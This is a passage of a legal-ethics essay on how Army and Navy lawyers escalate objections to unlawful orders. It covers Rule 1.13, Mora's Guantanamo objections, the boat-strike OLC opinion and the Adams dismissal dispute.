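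4. refer the matter to higher authority in the technical chain or ask it for guidance, going if necessary to the lawyer on the staff of the official's next superior;
5. advise the official, or others up to the head of the organization, that his personal legal interests are at risk and that he should consult a lawyer of his own.

The third measure gives a commander who has misunderstood the law a chance to change his mind before anyone else hears about it. It also warns a commander who understands the law that the lawyer may take the matter outside his headquarters. The fifth measure reminds the commander that he may be personally liable and that the lawyer cannot protect him, because she represents the Army, not him.

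The list is optional, so the Army's rule is weaker here than the Model Rule, under which referral upward is ordinarily mandatory. The Army's comments make up some of the difference. Under them, referral to a higher authority would ordinarily be necessary, and it "will be necessary" if the official persists against the lawyer's advice. Because comments cannot add obligations, the Army could discipline a lawyer who failed to refer a matter only for breaching the general duty to do what was reasonably necessary. That should not be hard if her commander had ignored her advice and she had told nobody else.

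### From a brigade to the Secretary

Suppose thieves steal rifles from a brigade's armory at a base in the United States. The brigade commander believes the rifles are in a nearby town and plans to send soldiers to search houses there without warrants. His lawyer is sure the searches would violate the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

She tells him so and asks him to reconsider. He answers that the rifles will be gone by the time a judge signs anything. She suggests getting a second opinion from the legal office at the division, the next level of command, and he refuses. She warns him that she must consider talking to more senior lawyers, then calls the division's staff judge advocate, the senior lawyer on the division commander's staff.

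Neither lawyer can cancel the order, but the division's lawyer advises the division commander, who can. The technical chain is useful because it takes the question around the official causing the problem to someone who outranks him, together with a lawyer who can explain it. If the searches were about to begin, the brigade's lawyer could call the division's lawyer without speaking to her own commander first.

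If the division commander sides with the brigade commander, the division's lawyer should consult lawyers at the next higher level of legal supervision. The corps commander, who has a different legal adviser, can stop the searches. According to the comments, "extreme cases" may have to go to one of the four lawyers the regulation designates as Senior Counsel. They are the General Counsel, the Army's top civilian lawyer; the Judge Advocate General, its top uniformed lawyer; and the chief lawyers of the Army Materiel Command and the Corps of Engineers. A case from a combat brigade would most naturally go to the Judge Advocate General, who can advise the Army's Chief of Staff and the Secretary of the Army.

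Each lawyer in the technical chain can take the matter to the next one up, so the brigade's lawyer does not need to know the Secretary or get an appointment with him. Simon's doubt that a government lawyer can reach the top therefore has less force here.

### If the Secretary insists

Paragraph (c) applies if "the highest authority that can act concerning the matter" insists on a clear violation or fails to deal with it in a timely and appropriate way. The regulation does not name this authority, but if the client is the Department of the Army, it is most naturally the Secretary. The lawyer may then consult senior Army lawyers at the same or higher levels of command, tell them her concerns and discuss alternatives that would avoid the violation. She may also stop representing the Army in the matter. She may never participate or assist in the illegal activity.

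Consultation adds little at this stage, because the senior lawyers at the Secretary's level are his General Counsel and the Judge Advocate General, and at least one of them has probably argued with him about the searches already. It would help more if a lawyer had gone up through the commanders without involving either of them, or if one of them had dropped the matter and the lawyer could try the other.

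Ending the representation is also harder than paragraph (c) suggests. Under the Army's version of Rule 1.16, a lawyer must continue if a competent authority orders her to, even when she has good cause to leave. If she represents the Army, her supervisory lawyers or the appropriate Senior Counsel have the authority to release her. If they refuse, she might have to keep advising the brigade about the theft while declining to help with the searches. If she does end the representation, paragraph (e) requires her to report this to her supervisory lawyer or to the lawyer for the next superior in the chain of command. At least one other lawyer will then know that she has withdrawn, which makes it harder for a commander to quietly replace her with someone more agreeable.

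The Army replaced the Model Rule's general permission to disclose outside the organization with this consultation among its own lawyers. It also omitted paragraph (d), the Model Rule's exception for lawyers who investigate or defend the organization. If paragraph (c) does not permit disclosure to outsiders, no exception is needed, and an Army litigator may consult senior lawyers as any other Army lawyer may.

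One comment makes this less certain. It describes paragraph (c) as an "additional basis upon which the lawyer may reveal information," beyond the exceptions in Rule 1.6, when the highest authority insists on a clear violation or fails to address it. The lawyer may reveal only what she reasonably believes necessary in the Army's best interests. The ABA's comment uses nearly the same words to refer to disclosure outside the organization, but the text of the Army's paragraph (c) mentions only senior Army lawyers.

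The Army may have adapted the ABA's comment without fully adjusting it to the new rule. An Army lawyer accused of leaking could argue that the comment permitted her to disclose information outside the Army. But the comment also makes sense if it concerns disclosure to other Army lawyers. Under another comment, a lawyer may not reveal client information even to them unless the representation or Rule 1.6 allows it. She therefore needs some authority to discuss the brigade's affairs with a senior lawyer at a different command, and paragraph (c) would provide it.

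The Army's comment on public business supports this narrower reading. The ABA writes that a different balance between confidentiality and preventing wrongdoing "may be" appropriate in government, while the Army writes that it "is" appropriate. But the disclosure the Army then discusses is from a commander's lawyer to "higher Army authority." The narrower reading is better, and a lawyer who relied on the broader one would be using a comment to contradict the text of the rule.

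Rule 1.6 still allows a lawyer to disclose confidential information if an Army official is using her services to further a crime or fraud by the organization. Since 2018, it has also required her to disclose what she reasonably believes necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. Rule 1.13 does not limit that duty, which could matter a great deal if an unlawful order is likely to kill someone. The duty probably would not cover the searches, since armed soldiers entering houses create a risk of injury but not a reasonable certainty of it.

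### Why the legal chain is separate

A judge advocate is also a commissioned officer who must obey the lawful orders of her superiors. If she could report only through her commander, he could order her to drop the matter. The technical chain gives her access to senior lawyers who do not work for him, and Congress has protected the advice that she and they give. Under the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *10 U.S.C. § 7037*, no officer or employee of the Defense Department may interfere with the Judge Advocate General's ability to give "independent legal advice" to the Secretary or the Chief of Staff, or with the ability of judge advocates serving with military units to give such advice to commanders. Older sources such as GovInfo (2017), the government's publications site, list the provision under its former number, section 3037(e).

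The statute protects the lawyer's ability to give advice, but it does not require anyone to follow that advice. The brigade commander may listen to his lawyer and send the soldiers out anyway, in which case she needs the reporting ladder. The statute binds officers and employees of the Defense Department, so on its face it does not restrain the President or his staff. It contains no penalty and does not mention the lawyer's evaluations or promotions. The Army's Rule 5.4 does provide that a lawyer's exercise of professional judgment cannot by itself justify an adverse evaluation, but only for lawyers who represent individuals, so it does not protect a lawyer who tells a commander that his order is illegal.

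Only the Secretary of the Army, who is at the top of the ladder, or the General Counsel acting for him may grant exceptions to the regulation. Exceptions must be consistent with controlling law, so the Secretary could not use one to authorize an unlawful search, but he could presumably excuse a lawyer from a step that only the regulation requires.

### The 1992 text and the Navy's rule

The original version, the Department of the Army's *Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers* (1992), already contained the five measures and left them optional. Substantial injury was not a condition either, although a comment discussed cases in which the Army "may be substantially injured." If the highest authority insisted on a clear violation, the lawyer could not assist in it and was allowed to end the representation. The rule did not mention consulting senior lawyers at that point or reporting the withdrawal.

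The 2018 revision added both steps. It also extended the duty to cover conduct adverse to the Army's legal interests, and paragraph (c) to cover an authority that fails to act in time. The ABA had already adopted a permission to disclose outside the organization, but the Army chose to strengthen its ladder and send the lawyer back to other Army lawyers instead.

The Navy's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Professional Conduct of Attorneys Practicing Under the Cognizance and Supervision* (2015), is worded more strictly. Under it, the lawyer's measures "shall include" asking for reconsideration, advising a separate legal opinion, referring the matter up the chain of command, or advising the official to consult a lawyer. The list ends with "or," so it is unclear whether the lawyer must take all of these measures or only one. The referral goes to higher authority in the chain of command,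 which may include the lawyer on the next superior's staff, whereas the Army directs its lawyers to the technical chain.

If the highest authority insists on a clear violation, the Navy lawyer must end the representation in the matter and report that she has done so. Because she has no choice, her refusal is easier to explain to an angry superior. But the rule also removes the person who objected, while an Army lawyer may stay and keep arguing as long as she does not assist the violation. The Navy offers its lawyers better protection if they ask for advice first. Under its rules, a lawyer will not face adverse action if she discloses all the relevant facts, receives written ethics advice from a supervisor or designated adviser, and reasonably relies on it.

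Neither the Army nor the Navy gives its lawyers the Model Rule's general permission to report outside the organization. A Navy lawyer whose state bar grants that permission cannot safely rely on it, because the Navy's regulation provides that its rules prevail over conflicting state rules when she works under the supervision of the Navy's Judge Advocate General.

### The removals of February 2025

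In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He claimed they would be "roadblocks to orders" from the President, according to TAG24's *Hegseth calls for "ruthless" review of US military's legal offices*. As reported there, he objected to what the lawyers would do, not to specific bad advice they had given.

The removals did not change the Army's written ladder. Someone else could fill the post of Judge Advocate General, and the General Counsel was also a Senior Counsel. When the Army recertified the regulation a month later, it still listed the Judge Advocate General as a Senior Counsel. But the Secretary of Defense, who had removed one of the lawyers to whom the most serious cases go, outranks the Secretary of the Army and is therefore above the top of the ladder.

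It is debatable whether these removals were interference under the statute. Hegseth could say that the law protects the advice, not the adviser's job, and that each successor is just as free to advise. Senior officials also need lawyers whose judgment they trust. But dismissing a lawyer because he may object is one of the most effective ways to prevent the objection, and his successor will know why the post was vacant. The statute's wording favors Hegseth because it refers to the ability to give advice, which the office retains, but its purpose favors his critics. The concern is greatest for junior lawyers, who may reasonably wonder whether a Judge Advocate General who owes his appointment to these removals will want to hear that an order is unlawful.

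The Army's ethics rules have a paragraph (e) for lawyers who withdraw, but no equivalent of the Model Rule's provision on lawyers who lose their jobs for reporting up. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §7037* summarizes the current statute as requiring the Secretary of Defense to notify the armed services committees within five days if the Judge Advocate General is removed before the end of a four-year term, and to explain why. This notice gives Congress a reason to ask questions, but it does not reinstate the Judge Advocate General.

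Hegseth has continued to reorganize the military's legal offices. In March 2026 he ordered a review of them, saying they were "bloated" and "duplicative" and drew judge advocates away from advising commanders in the field. In May he created a panel to examine the whole military legal system. According to Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026), the Defense Department's general counsel will oversee the panel, which will report to Hegseth, who had earlier disbanded an independent review panel that reported to Congress. Ira Rushing, a National Guard judge advocate, told the newspaper that the system needed reform, citing boards that take close to two years to correct military records. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force general and judge advocate, said Hegseth had offered no evidence that lawyers were slowing battlefield decisions.

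The reviews could also change who has the statute's protection. The Czech news site natoaktual.cz, citing Military.com, reported that the Pentagon was considering moving some legal jobs from uniformed lawyers to civilian employees. The Army's civilian lawyers are subject to the same Rule 1.13, including its ladder. But the part of the statute that protects advice to commanders mentions only judge advocates, so a civilian who took over the brigade lawyer's job would have the duty to report up without that protection for her advice.

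## Two objections inside the Pentagon, 2002 and 2025

The Army's and the Navy's reporting ladders each end at the top of one military department, but the Secretary of Defense makes many of the Pentagon's most serious decisions himself and can ask the Justice Department whether they are legal. In 2002 the Navy's general counsel objected to one such decision and temporarily stopped it. In 2025, according to press reports that the Pentagon disputes, the senior lawyer at a regional military command objected to another and was overruled.

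### What the Navy's general counsel learned

Alberto Mora was a political appointee and the Navy's top civilian lawyer. In *Statement for the Record*, Mora (2004) gave the Navy's inspector general an account, with dates, of what he did about the interrogation of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, the U.S. naval base in Cuba. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) relies on that account for most of his meetings. The committee also questioned several people he had dealt with and reported things he could not have known at the time.

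On December 17, 2002, David Brant, the director of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS), told Mora that his agents at Guantanamo had learned that interrogators from a separate intelligence task force were abusing detainees. The agents had heard that someone at a "high level" in Washington had authorized at least part of the abuse. Brant asked whether Mora wanted to know more.

Mora could have declined to hear more. The Navy ran the base but not the interrogations, and he had no official responsibility for them. The duty to report up under Model Rule 1.13 covers only matters related to the lawyer's representation, so he probably had no such duty. But he oversaw NCIS, and he felt he had to hear the rest.

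The next day Michael Gelles, the chief psychologist at NCIS, described what the agents had found and explained what he called "force drift." Interrogators who think some force works tend to conclude that more will work better. The interrogators at Guantanamo were young and had little training. Everyone at the meeting, including the Navy's Judge Advocate General, Michael Lohr, thought the treatment was unlawful.

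On December 19 the Army's general counsel, Steven Morello, gave Mora the paperwork. The commander of the intelligence task force had asked in October to use three categories of increasingly harsh techniques. On December 2 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had approved the first two categories and one technique from the third, on the recommendation of William Haynes, the Defense Department's general counsel. The approved list included stress positions, hooding, isolation and the use of detainees' phobias, such as a fear of dogs. In a handwritten note, Rumsfeld said he stood for eight to ten hours a day and asked why detainees could be made to stand for only four.

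Lieutenant Colonel Diane Beaver, the task force's staff judge advocate, wrote the legal analysis attached to the request. As Mora summarized it, she concluded that the law prohibited torture but that interrogators could inflict cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment with near impunity, because no court would have jurisdiction over Guantanamo. Mora thought her analysis was incompetent. Beaver later told the committee that she had expected lawyers at the highest levels to review her work and was shocked when the department relied on it. Haynes told the committee that he had raised legal concerns with Rumsfeld in person but had written nothing to support his own analysis.

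Other lawyers had tried to intervene before Mora knew anything. In November the military services had raised legal concerns about many of the techniques and called for further review, but according to the committee, Haynes quashed a legal review by the Joint Staff, which serves the military's most senior officer. Morello told Mora that the Army's lawyers "had tried to stop it" and had been advised not to question the decision further. Beaver's opinion had gone up the chain of command with the request, and the lawyers who might have corrected it either lacked the authority to do so or did not use that authority.

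### From the first meeting to the suspension

In a very short meeting on December 20, Mora briefed the Secretary of the Navy, Gordon England, who told him to use his judgment. If Mora's client was the Navy, he needed some authority to take the matter to Haynes, who represented a larger organization. England's answer gave him that authority.

Mora saw Haynes that afternoon. Haynes disagreed that the approved techniques were torture. Mora asked him whether the memo's wording allowed interrogators to keep a detainee in a completely dark cell for a month, or to shut him in a coffin. Mora assumed Rumsfeld's staff had been too busy to think the memo through, and he left for a family Christmas in Miami confident that Haynes would have it withdrawn.

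On January 6 Brant told Mora that nothing had changed. Mora began to suspect that the policy was deliberate and decided he needed "a constituency within the Pentagon" to reverse it. Over the next nine days he made his case to the Navy's under secretary, a special assistant to Rumsfeld, the legal adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the other services' general counsels and senior uniformed lawyers.

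He saw Haynes again on January 9 and gave him a draft memorandum by a Navy lawyer, Commander Stephen Gallotta. Gallotta thought two of the techniques Rumsfeld had not approved, threats of death and making a detainee believe he was suffocating, would probably be torture under federal law. He thought the techniques in the second category, which Rumsfeld had approved, could also become torture, depending on how often interrogators used them and in what combinations.

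Haynes answered that some officials believed the techniques were necessary to get information from the few detainees they thought were involved in the September 11 attacks. Mora said that if a detainee knew of an imminent nuclear attack, he would probably torture the man himself and accept the consequences, but that this was no reason to legalize torture. He told Haynes to "protect your client," warning that Rumsfeld could lose his job over the policy and that it could damage the presidency.

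Haynes's client was the Defense Department, not Rumsfeld. Mora's appeal blurred the two, which is the confusion Simon warns against. It was still good advocacy, because Rumsfeld's interest in avoiding a scandal and the department's interest in obeying the law supported the same decision.

Haynes called the next day to say that Rumsfeld had been briefed on Mora's concerns and that changes might come the following week. On January 15 Mora lost patience and sent Haynes a draft memorandum that "strongly non-concurred" with the techniques and described them as, at worst, torture. He told Haynes by telephone that he would sign it late that afternoon unless he heard definitively that the techniques had been or were being suspended. When they met later that day, Haynes returned the draft and said that Rumsfeld was suspending the techniques. Rumsfeld's order withdrew his blanket approval of the second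 category and of the one technique from the third.

The memorandum may not deserve all the credit. General James Hill, head of Southern Command, which was responsible for Guantanamo, told the committee that Rumsfeld had telephoned him days earlier to ask whether the interrogation of a detainee, Mohammed al-Khatani, should continue. Hill recommended continuing it. Rumsfeld agreed, but later called back and ordered a halt. So Rumsfeld already had doubts, though Mora's complaints may have caused them. The threat to sign probably affected the timing. A signed memorandum would have been a permanent record that one of the department's senior lawyers thought its Secretary had authorized torture, and Mora had already warned Haynes that defense lawyers would use Rumsfeld's handwritten note at trial.

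### The working group and the March 2003 opinion

Rumsfeld also ordered a working group to study interrogation, and on January 17 Haynes put the Air Force's general counsel, Mary Walker, in charge of it. Its members included Mora and several others who had objected. By January 25 they had drafted a legal analysis concluding that the international treaty against torture applied to the Guantanamo interrogations, and they had adopted Gallotta's view of the techniques.

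Haynes had meanwhile asked OLC for an opinion to guide the group, and a draft arrived within about two weeks. At Haynes's direction, Walker told the members to treat it as authoritative and replace their own analysis with it. Jane Dalton, the legal adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the committee that she and her colleagues heard they "could not argue against the OLC opinion." Mora warned Walker by email that the draft was "fundamentally in error" and might give some people "a false sense of comfort." Walker replied that she disagreed and believed Haynes did too.

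On February 6 Mora met John Yoo, the draft's principal author at OLC, and asked him whether the President could order torture. Yoo said yes. When Mora objected, Yoo said his own job was to state the law, and that Mora's view was a policy matter that the administration might wish to discuss. Mora asked where he could have that discussion. "I don't know," Yoo replied. "Maybe here in the Pentagon?" But Walker was telling the Pentagon's lawyers that OLC's answer was final.

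Yoo signed the opinion on March 14. He defined torture so narrowly that physical pain qualified only if it matched the pain of organ failure or death. He also concluded that federal statutes against assault, maiming and torture did not apply to properly authorized military interrogations of enemy combatants during an armed conflict. Even if they did apply, he wrote, the Justice Department could not enforce them, because they would intrude on the President's power as commander in chief.

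Mora had told Haynes in February to put the group's report in a drawer and never let it out. An early February draft had recommended 36 techniques, including waterboarding, which makes a detainee feel he is drowning. Mora expected to receive the final version for clearance and planned to record his disagreement then, but it never came. The last draft in his files was dated March 2, and he came to assume that nobody had finished the report. When Haynes assured Senator Patrick Leahy in June 2003 that the department's policy was never to torture detainees or treat them cruelly, Mora emailed Haynes that he was proud to be on his team.

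In May 2004, Mora heard the report mentioned in televised hearings on prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and telephoned an Air Force lawyer. He learned that the report was final, and that officials had briefed Hill and the Guantanamo commander on it more than a year earlier. Leaving Mora off the distribution list had worked better than overruling him, because a lawyer who knows he has lost an argument can take it to someone more senior, and Mora believed he had won.

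In December 2003 the new head of OLC, Jack Goldsmith, advised Haynes not to rely on the March opinion, which Goldsmith later called "legally flawed." Mora wrote in July 2004 that he was confident the abuse at Guantanamo had ended with the January suspension. But the committee found that after the suspension, staff there wrote special interrogation plans modeled on the Khatani interrogation and began one before anyone approved it.

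Mora kept his job throughout. The New York Times' *Senior Pentagon lawyer wrote DoD officials could be prosecuted for torture* reports that he retired after more than four years in the post, and that senior uniformed lawyers in all the services had also objected sharply. He could approach Haynes almost as a peer, and in January 2003 he was arguing against a lieutenant colonel's brief. After OLC issued its opinion, his same arguments had no effect.

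### The lawyer at Southern Command

Southern Command, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean, was also responsible for the military's 2025 campaign against boats that the government suspected of carrying drugs. In August, before the strikes began, the command's staff judge advocate raised concerns about their legality, according to an NBC News report republished by Digitpatrox. NBC cited six people, including two senior U.S. officials and two senior congressional aides. The Independent, summarizing the same report, identifies the lawyer as Marine Colonel Paul Meagher. He reportedly feared that the strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings and expose the service members who carried them out to legal consequences.

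NBC's sources said that more senior officials, including some at OLC, overruled him. No published account traces his advice from one office to the next, as Mora's statement does. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told The Intercept (2025) that resistance from the Joint Staff and Southern Command seemed to have led the administration to obtain a "permission slip from OLC" and a White House directive telling the Pentagon to develop the options.

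The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that any lawyer at the Pentagon or Southern Command had raised legal objections, according to Particle.news' *DOJ Overruled SOUTHCOM JAG on Boat Strike Legality as Pentagon Denies Objections*. Just Security, an online law journal, cites a Washington Post story in which an anonymous official made a similar claim and said that nobody on an eight-member interagency legal panel had dissented. But the Post also reported in that story that the administration had removed government lawyers who raised concerns.

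NBC's version is more plausible because six people with different employers gave it, but neither side has produced a document. Without one, it is impossible to know whether Meagher told his commander that the strikes would be illegal or only that they carried serious legal risk. The difference matters because, under the ethics rules, the duty to report up depends on what the lawyer knows.

A Marine lawyer is presumably bound by the Navy's ethics rules, which require him to stop representing the client in a matter if the highest authority insists on a clear violation of law. No report indicates whether Meagher withdrew. If OLC had already approved the strikes, he would have found it hard to call them a clear violation, even if he disagreed with OLC's reasoning.

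On September 2, 2025, the first strike destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and left survivors clinging to the wreck. According to The Intercept, Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, asked his staff judge advocate, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, whether the military could lawfully attack them again. Her answer is not public. A second strike killed two survivors. Even if OLC had decided the boat was a lawful target, the law protecting shipwrecked people raised a separate question, and Hamaguchi had less than an hour to answer it.

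### What OLC concluded, and the government's case

The opinion remains secret, though members of Congress have read it and described its reasoning. Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama* reports that it is 49 pages long, is signed by T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, and rests on the theory that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug smugglers. The administration sought the opinion in July 2025, and it also concludes that troops who take part in the strikes would not face prosecution, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes*.

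Sources disagree about its date. Truthout gives September 5, three days after the first strike, while Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Argue Trump Orders Have 'Murdered Over 210 Civilians'* gives July. If the September date is right, Meagher lost to advice that OLC had not yet signed. That would have a precedent in 2003, when Yoo's draft governed the working group for about six weeks before he signed the final version.

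The government defends the strikes as acts of war rather than policing. In an armed conflict, soldiers may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them, even if the fighters pose no immediate threat. President Trump has designated several cartels as terrorist organizations, and Hegseth compares the traffickers to al Qaeda. A White House official told MS NOW, in *Secret memo, public strikes*, that every strike took place in international waters and complied with the law of armed conflict, and that intelligence agencies had tied each vessel to a designated group then carrying drugs that could kill Americans. Administrations of both parties have also claimed that the President can order limited military force without Congress, and OLC has often agreed.

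Most critics dispute the premise that there is an armed conflict, because much of the rest follows from it. Finucane told MS NOW that some of the groups are not capable of fighting an armed conflict with the United States, and that the administration was using military tools on what is essentially a public health or law enforcement problem. Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. is still killing people at sea. It must explain why*, adds that a terrorist designation does not by itself authorize lethal force, and that Congress has never authorized force against the cartels. He also objects to a theory, which Politico attributed to administration lawyers, that the target is the cargo and not the crew. He writes that a police officer could not fire a rocket at a car and claim to have been aiming at the cocaine.

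The critics have the stronger argument. A war with an organized armed group requires something closer to sustained fighting than to shipping drugs, however many people the drugs kill. But the government has published too little to show how OLC dealt with that objection, so its case may be stronger than it looks.

Some military lawyers consider it normal for OLC to decide such a question alone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* quotes a retired senior Air Force lawyer who thought it was a policy matter on which the services' top lawyers would have little say. Another agreed that it was "not unusual" for OLC to act without consulting those lawyers, but thought their experience could be valuable. The post of Air Force Judge Advocate General was still vacant nine months after Hegseth's removals.

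### The lawsuit over the opinion

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its New York affiliate and the Center for Constitutional Rights sued to obtain the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act. On September 30, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan rejected two of the government's three grounds for secrecy, the privileges for internal deliberations and attorney-client communications. By then the military had carried out 70 strikes and killed at least 234 people, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo*.

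The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that the Defense Department had treated the opinion as "its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes." An agency can usually keep its lawyers' advice confidential, but not once it has adopted the advice as its working law. The ruling therefore supports the account from NBC's sources, in which the officers planning the strikes treated OLC's view as the law and Meagher's as an opinion.

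On October 27, Engelmayer gave the government fourteen days to tell him in confidence who had seen the opinion and why, as Diario Libre's *Un juez de EE. UU. exige aclarar quién accedió al informe* (2026) reports. He wanted this information to decide whether the constitutional privilege for presidential communications still protects the opinion. He did not rule on that question or on whether the strikes were legal.

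On November 18 the Legal Accountability Center, an advocacy group, filed a bar complaint against Gaiser. According to Truthout, the group alleges that he failed to exercise independent judgment and gave legal cover to unlawful killings. If the Justice Department adopts its proposed regulation on state bars, complaints like this one may become much harder to pursue.

### Why an OLC opinion ends the argument

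Three sections of Title 28 of the U.S. Code govern when the Attorney General gives legal opinions. Section 511 requires the Attorney General to advise the President on questions of law when the President requires it. Section 512 allows the head of an executive department to require an opinion on legal questions that arise in running the department. Under section 513, the Secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force must send the Attorney General "for disposition" any legal question that arises in that department and that no statute assigns to another officer. The Attorney General has delegated the writing of these opinions by regulation to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC).

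The three sections establish who may ask OLC for an opinion and who must give it. They do not make the opinion binding, as Mora thought a statute did, although "disposition" in section 513 suggests that the Attorney General's answer settles the matter. The opinions' binding force comes mostly from long practice within the executive branch. In 2003 it also came from Haynes, who chose not to let the working group argue with Yoo's draft.

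None of these sections allows a staff lawyer to request an opinion. Section 513 would not have helped Mora much even with England's support, because the interrogations did not arise in the administration of the Navy. Meagher would have needed Hegseth, who wanted the strikes, to request an opinion for him.

President Trump put the practice into a written order on February 18, 2025, about six months before Meagher reportedly objected. Section 7 of Executive Order 14215 makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General controlling on all executive branch employees in their official duties. No employee may advance a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States unless the President, or the Attorney General in writing, authorizes it.

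The order is mainly meant to bring independent regulatory agencies under presidential control, so it also affects the lawyers whose reporting ladder had seemed clearest. Under the order, the Attorney General's answer to a legal question now prevails over that of the commissioners at the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Read narrowly, section 7 leaves some room for dissent. A lawyer who tells her supervisor that an opinion is wrong is not stating the position of the United States, and the section does not forbid her to ask the Attorney General to reconsider. On a broader reading, advising a commander is an official duty, so a staff judge advocate who called a strike unlawful after OLC had approved it would be defying the order. The narrow reading is better because Congress has protected military lawyers' independent advice by statute, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But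 a colonel might still stay silent to avoid becoming the test case.

An OLC opinion also makes the duty to report up harder to trigger, because a lawyer may think OLC is wrong but be unable to say she knows it is. She has some reason to accept OLC's answer, much as a junior lawyer does with a supervisor's under Rule 5.2. If she reports past OLC, the only people above it in the executive branch are the Attorney General, on whose behalf it writes, and the President, who may have ordered the conduct.

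### Whether an opinion makes conduct lawful

An OLC opinion cannot change a statute. The federal ban on torture did not change between the summer of 2003 and January 2004, although Goldsmith had by then told Haynes not to rely on Yoo's opinion. If the opinion had made the techniques legal, withdrawing it would have made them illegal, and OLC would have been legislating both times.

A defender of OLC could answer that this is true but makes little practical difference. The Justice Department decides whom to prosecute for federal crimes, and it is very unlikely to charge someone for following its own advice. Many disputes about military force never reach a judge. If nobody outside the executive branch will rule on the question, OLC's answer is final in practice.

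This describes the opinion's power well, but it doesn't show that the opinion is right. An administration can withdraw its predecessor's opinions, and a court may eventually hear a case. Even after a withdrawal, people who relied on the opinion while it was in force have a defense. Courts have held that the government generally may not punish someone for conduct that the responsible officials told him was legal. In the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, Congress gave interrogators a defense if they did not know that an officially authorized practice was unlawful and a person of ordinary sense would not have known it either. The act made good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice an important factor. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder announced that the Justice Department would not prosecute interrogators who had acted in good faith and within OLC's guidance.

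In each case the protection depends on whether the reliance was reasonable, so it varies from person to person. A drone operator who has never seen the classified opinion and knows only that government lawyers have approved the mission has a strong claim to it. An interrogator who goes beyond the approved techniques has a much weaker one. A retired judge advocate writing in Just Security considers the boat strikes murder, but he thinks the longer they continue under the armed-conflict theory, the less likely any one service member is to face a court.

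The officials who asked for the opinion are in a worse position than the people who acted on it. They may have known that other competent lawyers had already called the conduct illegal, and a court could ask whether they requested the opinion to get advice or protection. A lawyer therefore has reason to put her objection in writing even when she expects OLC to overrule her, because the document can later show what her superiors knew. Mora never signed his memorandum of January 15, 2003, but he kept the draft and attached it to his statement to the inspector general eighteen months later.

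## The Adams prosecution, 2025: from the Attorney General to the judge

Mora and Meagher took their objections to other officials in the executive branch, at a time when no judge could rule on them. Danielle Sassoon's dispute with the Justice Department in February 2025 concerned a criminal case that was already in court. Her superiors wanted to drop the case, which required the judge's permission. They could be stopped either by the Attorney General withdrawing the order to drop it or by the judge refusing permission.

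Sassoon had been the acting U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York, the Justice Department's chief prosecutor in Manhattan, for about three weeks. In September 2024, when Damian Williams was U.S. Attorney, a grand jury had indicted New York City's mayor, Eric Adams, on five counts, including bribery, wire fraud and soliciting foreign campaign contributions. The charges concerned travel benefits and donations he had allegedly accepted from Turkish nationals. Judge Dale Ho had set the trial for April 21, 2025.

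### The order to dismiss

Ho's opinion in *United States of America v. Eric Adams* (2025) describes most of the sequence. On January 31 Emil Bove, the acting Deputy Attorney General and the department's second-ranking official, met the prosecutors and Adams's lawyers. Three days later the defense lawyers wrote to Bove that the case was making it harder for Adams to help with immigration enforcement. They listed steps he had the power to take, such as letting federal immigration agents reopen an office at the Rikers Island jail.

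On February 10 Bove directed Sassoon to seek dismissal "without prejudice," which would leave the government free to bring the same charges again. He argued that the timing of the charges and Williams's later public statements had created an appearance of impropriety and interfered with the 2025 mayoral election. He also argued that the prosecution kept Adams from giving his full attention to illegal immigration and violent crime. Bove wrote that the department had reached this decision without assessing the evidence or the legal theories, and that he did not question the integrity of the prosecutors. A new U.S. Attorney would review the case after the November election.

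### Sassoon's letter to the Attorney General

On February 12, Sassoon wrote to Attorney General Pam Bondi, whom she had never met. In the letter, which circulates as *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon* (2025), she mainly asked Bondi to meet her and reconsider, and offered to resign only if Bondi would do neither.

Sassoon argued that neither of Bove's reasons could support a dismissal. Williams had not started the investigation or managed it from day to day, and career prosecutors had recommended or approved the charges. The indictment came nine months before the primary election, and she knew of no case in which the department had considered that too close. If Williams's conduct had damaged public confidence, she could seek a new indictment from another grand jury under her own leadership. Her office was ready to add a charge that Adams had conspired to obstruct justice by destroying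 evidence and telling others to lie to the FBI.

Sassoon objected more seriously to the second reason, describing the proposed dismissal as a reward for a promise of help with immigration enforcement. She wrote in a footnote that Adams's lawyers had "repeatedly urged what amounted to a quid pro quo" at the January meeting. Bove had rebuked a member of her team for taking notes and had the notes collected. He had compared the dismissal to the 2022 exchange of the Russian arms dealer Viktor Bout for an American prisoner. Sassoon answered that the Bout exchange was between two countries, neither of which had to obey the other's laws, while Adams was a citizen seeking a personal benefit in return for something he had no right to refuse.

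She also noticed that a dismissal without prejudice would not remove the distraction. Adams would still face a possible trial, and he would know that the government might refile the charges if it was dissatisfied with his cooperation.

Sassoon did not cite Rule 1.13, but she did much of what its comments recommend. She raised the matter with the official who gave the order, then with his superior, and she proposed a lawful alternative. The rule itself may not have required this, because it applies to a known violation of law, and what she described may have been only a breach of the department's policies and of professional standards. The comments would still have allowed her to refer such an important matter to a higher official.

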